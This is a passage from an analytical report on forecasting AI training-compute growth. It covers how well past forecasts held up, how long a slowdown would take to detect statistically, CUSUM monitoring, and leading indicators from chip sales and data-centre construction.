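All three models fall between the 4x and 5x forecasts. For GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Ultra this is weak evidence, because Epoch AI fitted the rate to data that ran to May 2024 and included both models. Grok 4 is a real test because it came out a year after the data ended. Growth from GPT-3 to Grok 4 averaged 4.3x a year.

Someone forecasting in June 2020 with only the older data would have had to choose between growth rates of 3.2x a year for notable models and 6.9x a year for the frontier. Epoch AI notes that this range makes the projection much more uncertain but still reasonably consistent with GPT-4 and Gemini. By July 2025 the two forecasts differ by a factor of about 50. Grok 4 falls between them, but a range that wide is easy to hit. Epoch AI also describes 5x a year as similar to the frontier trend before 2020,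 although its own estimate for that period is 6.9x.

The choice of dates also favors the forecast, because each check comes just after a new record, when the series is highest relative to the trend. At the end of 2024, growth of 4x to 5x a year from GPT-3 would have given 1.8 to 4.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but the record was still Gemini 1.0 Ultra's 5 × 10²⁵. A check then would have shown an overestimate by a factor of 3.5 to 10, while a check seven months later would have shown a success. Fixing the dates in advance prevents forecasters from timing checks to follow new records.

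### How long a slowdown takes to show

If growth falls from 5x to 2.5x a year, the slope falls from 0.70 to 0.40 orders of magnitude a year, a difference of δ = 0.30. The analyst wants to know when this difference reaches two standard errors.

If records scatter around a fixed line, the analyst can fit a new line to the n yearly records since the change. The standard error of its slope is

s / √(n(n² − 1)/12)

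With the worked example's scatter of s = 0.29, the standard error is 0.21 after three years and 0.13 after four. The slowdown therefore reaches two standard errors in the fourth year.

If compute follows a random walk, the estimate of the new rate is the average of the n annual changes since the slowdown, and its standard error is K/√n. Setting δ equal to twice this value gives

n = (2K/δ)²

With K = 0.55, this is about 13.5, so the slowdown needs fourteen annual changes. The same calculation for other slowdowns gives:

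| Growth falls from 5x a year to | Years needed, fixed line | Years needed, random walk |
|---|---|---|
| 4x | 8 | 130 |
| 2.5x | 4 | 14 |
| 1x (no growth) | 3 | 3 |

A complete stop would show quickly under either model. A modest slowdown could go unnoticed for a very long time if shocks last.

These times are optimistic because they assume that the analyst knows when growth changed and how large the shocks are, that the shocks are independent, and that a compute estimate exists for every year. Even under these assumptions, the analyst has only about an even chance of detecting the change by then, because the times mark when the expected difference reaches two standard errors. An 80% chance of detecting a fall to 2.5x would take five years with a fixed line and about 27 years with a random walk.

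The calculation also assumes that the old growth rate is known. This assumption matters little for the fixed line, where four years is still enough when the old slope is estimated from six records. It matters a great deal for the random walk, because an old rate estimated from five annual changes has a standard error of 0.25. A difference of 0.30 then cannot reach two standard errors, however long the analyst waits. With fifteen earlier changes and the same K, reaching two standard errors would take more than a century.

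Even in the more favourable model, then, a slowdown that began in January 2026 would not reach two standard errors until the record for the end of 2029. By then, the old trend would overestimate compute by a factor of 16.

### Monitoring as new data arrive

An analyst who repeats an ordinary 5% test every year will eventually get a false alarm. Sequential methods set the threshold to account for repeated checks. A common one is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954 for industrial quality control.

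To watch for a slowdown in a random walk, the analyst updates a running score each year:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + (b − change_t)/K − k)

Here b is the expected annual change and k is an allowance for ordinary noise, usually half the slowdown the analyst wants to detect, in units of K. Slow years raise the score and fast years lower it, but never below zero, so a long run of fast years doesn't hide a later slowdown. The analyst raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold H.

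For a fall from 5x to 2.5x with K = 0.55, k is 0.27. A standard approximation for normally distributed shocks gives the following averages:

| Threshold H | Time between false alarms | Time to detect the slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19 years | 6 years |
| 3 | 43 years | 9 years |
| 4 | 87 years | 13 years |

Detecting a slowdown earlier requires accepting more false alarms. If the trend line is held fixed, the shortfall grows every year, and a CUSUM (cumulative sum) of deviations from the line would typically give an alarm within two or three years, provided the old line is known accurately.

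With 5x as the expected growth, the scores for the records from 2021 to 2025 are 0, 0.8, 0, 1.0 and 0.2. Even the flat year of 2024 raised the score only to 1.0, half the threshold of 2. If an analyst repeated Grok 4's estimate for 2026 and 2027 because no newer figure was public, the score would rise to 1.2 and then 2.2, triggering an alarm. The score should stay unchanged in a year with missing data. When a new record appears, the analyst can spread its growth over the whole gap.

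### Series that might change sooner

Developers need chips and data centres before they can train a larger model, so a slowdown could appear there first. Chip sales data are also available quarterly. Epoch AI fitted a line to sales from 2022 to 2025 and found that the computing power sold grew 3.3x a year, with a 90% interval of 2.7x to 4.1x. That interval implies quarterly scatter of roughly 0.24 orders of magnitude. If the scatter is independent, a halving of the growth factor would reach two standard errors after about eight quarters, half the time that annual compute records need around a fixed line.

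That single rate does not show the slowdown in sales growth after 2023, and the newest figures may reflect a lull between chip generations, as Epoch AI notes. Sales of a single product can also jump suddenly. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the computing power of the Google AI chips (TPUs) that Broadcom shipped doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, which would be 16x growth if sustained for a year.

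Incomplete data can also make growth appear to slow. In the dataset behind the 3.3x estimate, NVIDIA's figures for the last quarter of 2025 stop on 26 October, when the company's fiscal quarter ended, so its sales appear to collapse in that quarter. Figures for several smaller chip makers start only in 2024, which slightly raises the measured growth.

The larger difficulty is that chip sales and training runs can grow at different rates for years. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20% to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. They could raise that share while sales slowed, but at most three- to fivefold. They could also train smaller models while sales grew quickly, if they used more chips to serve customers. Epoch AI's estimates of each developer's capacity don't separate training from serving customers, and neither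 do figures for developers' spending. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, but neither figure gives the size of its largest training run.

Data-centre construction gives the longest warning, because satellite images and building permits reveal projects years before they open. As of June 2026, Epoch AI expected no site to be meaningfully larger than SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. On the fitted trend of 3.3x a year, the record for the largest site would more than quadruple between July 2026 and October 2027. To someone tracking only completed sites, this gap would probably look like a slowdown. But the construction data suggest a return to trend around the start of 2028, when two much larger sites should open. A delay of a year or more in opening those sites would be a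 better sign of a slowdown than the gap itself.

The trend in the size of the largest site is uncertain because it rests on ten observations. When Epoch AI varied their dates and sizes within plausible errors, the growth factor ranged from 2.3x to 5.1x a year. Site size is also an imperfect guide to the size of training runs, because an owner may divide a large site among several jobs, or a developer may connect several smaller sites for one run.

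Watching more series brings more false alarms. If three independent series each produce one every twenty years, together they produce one about every seven years. The forecaster should therefore set the thresholds for all the series in advance. An alarm in the chip or construction series should raise the forecast probability of a slowdown, but it is not yet a reason to replace the growth rate.
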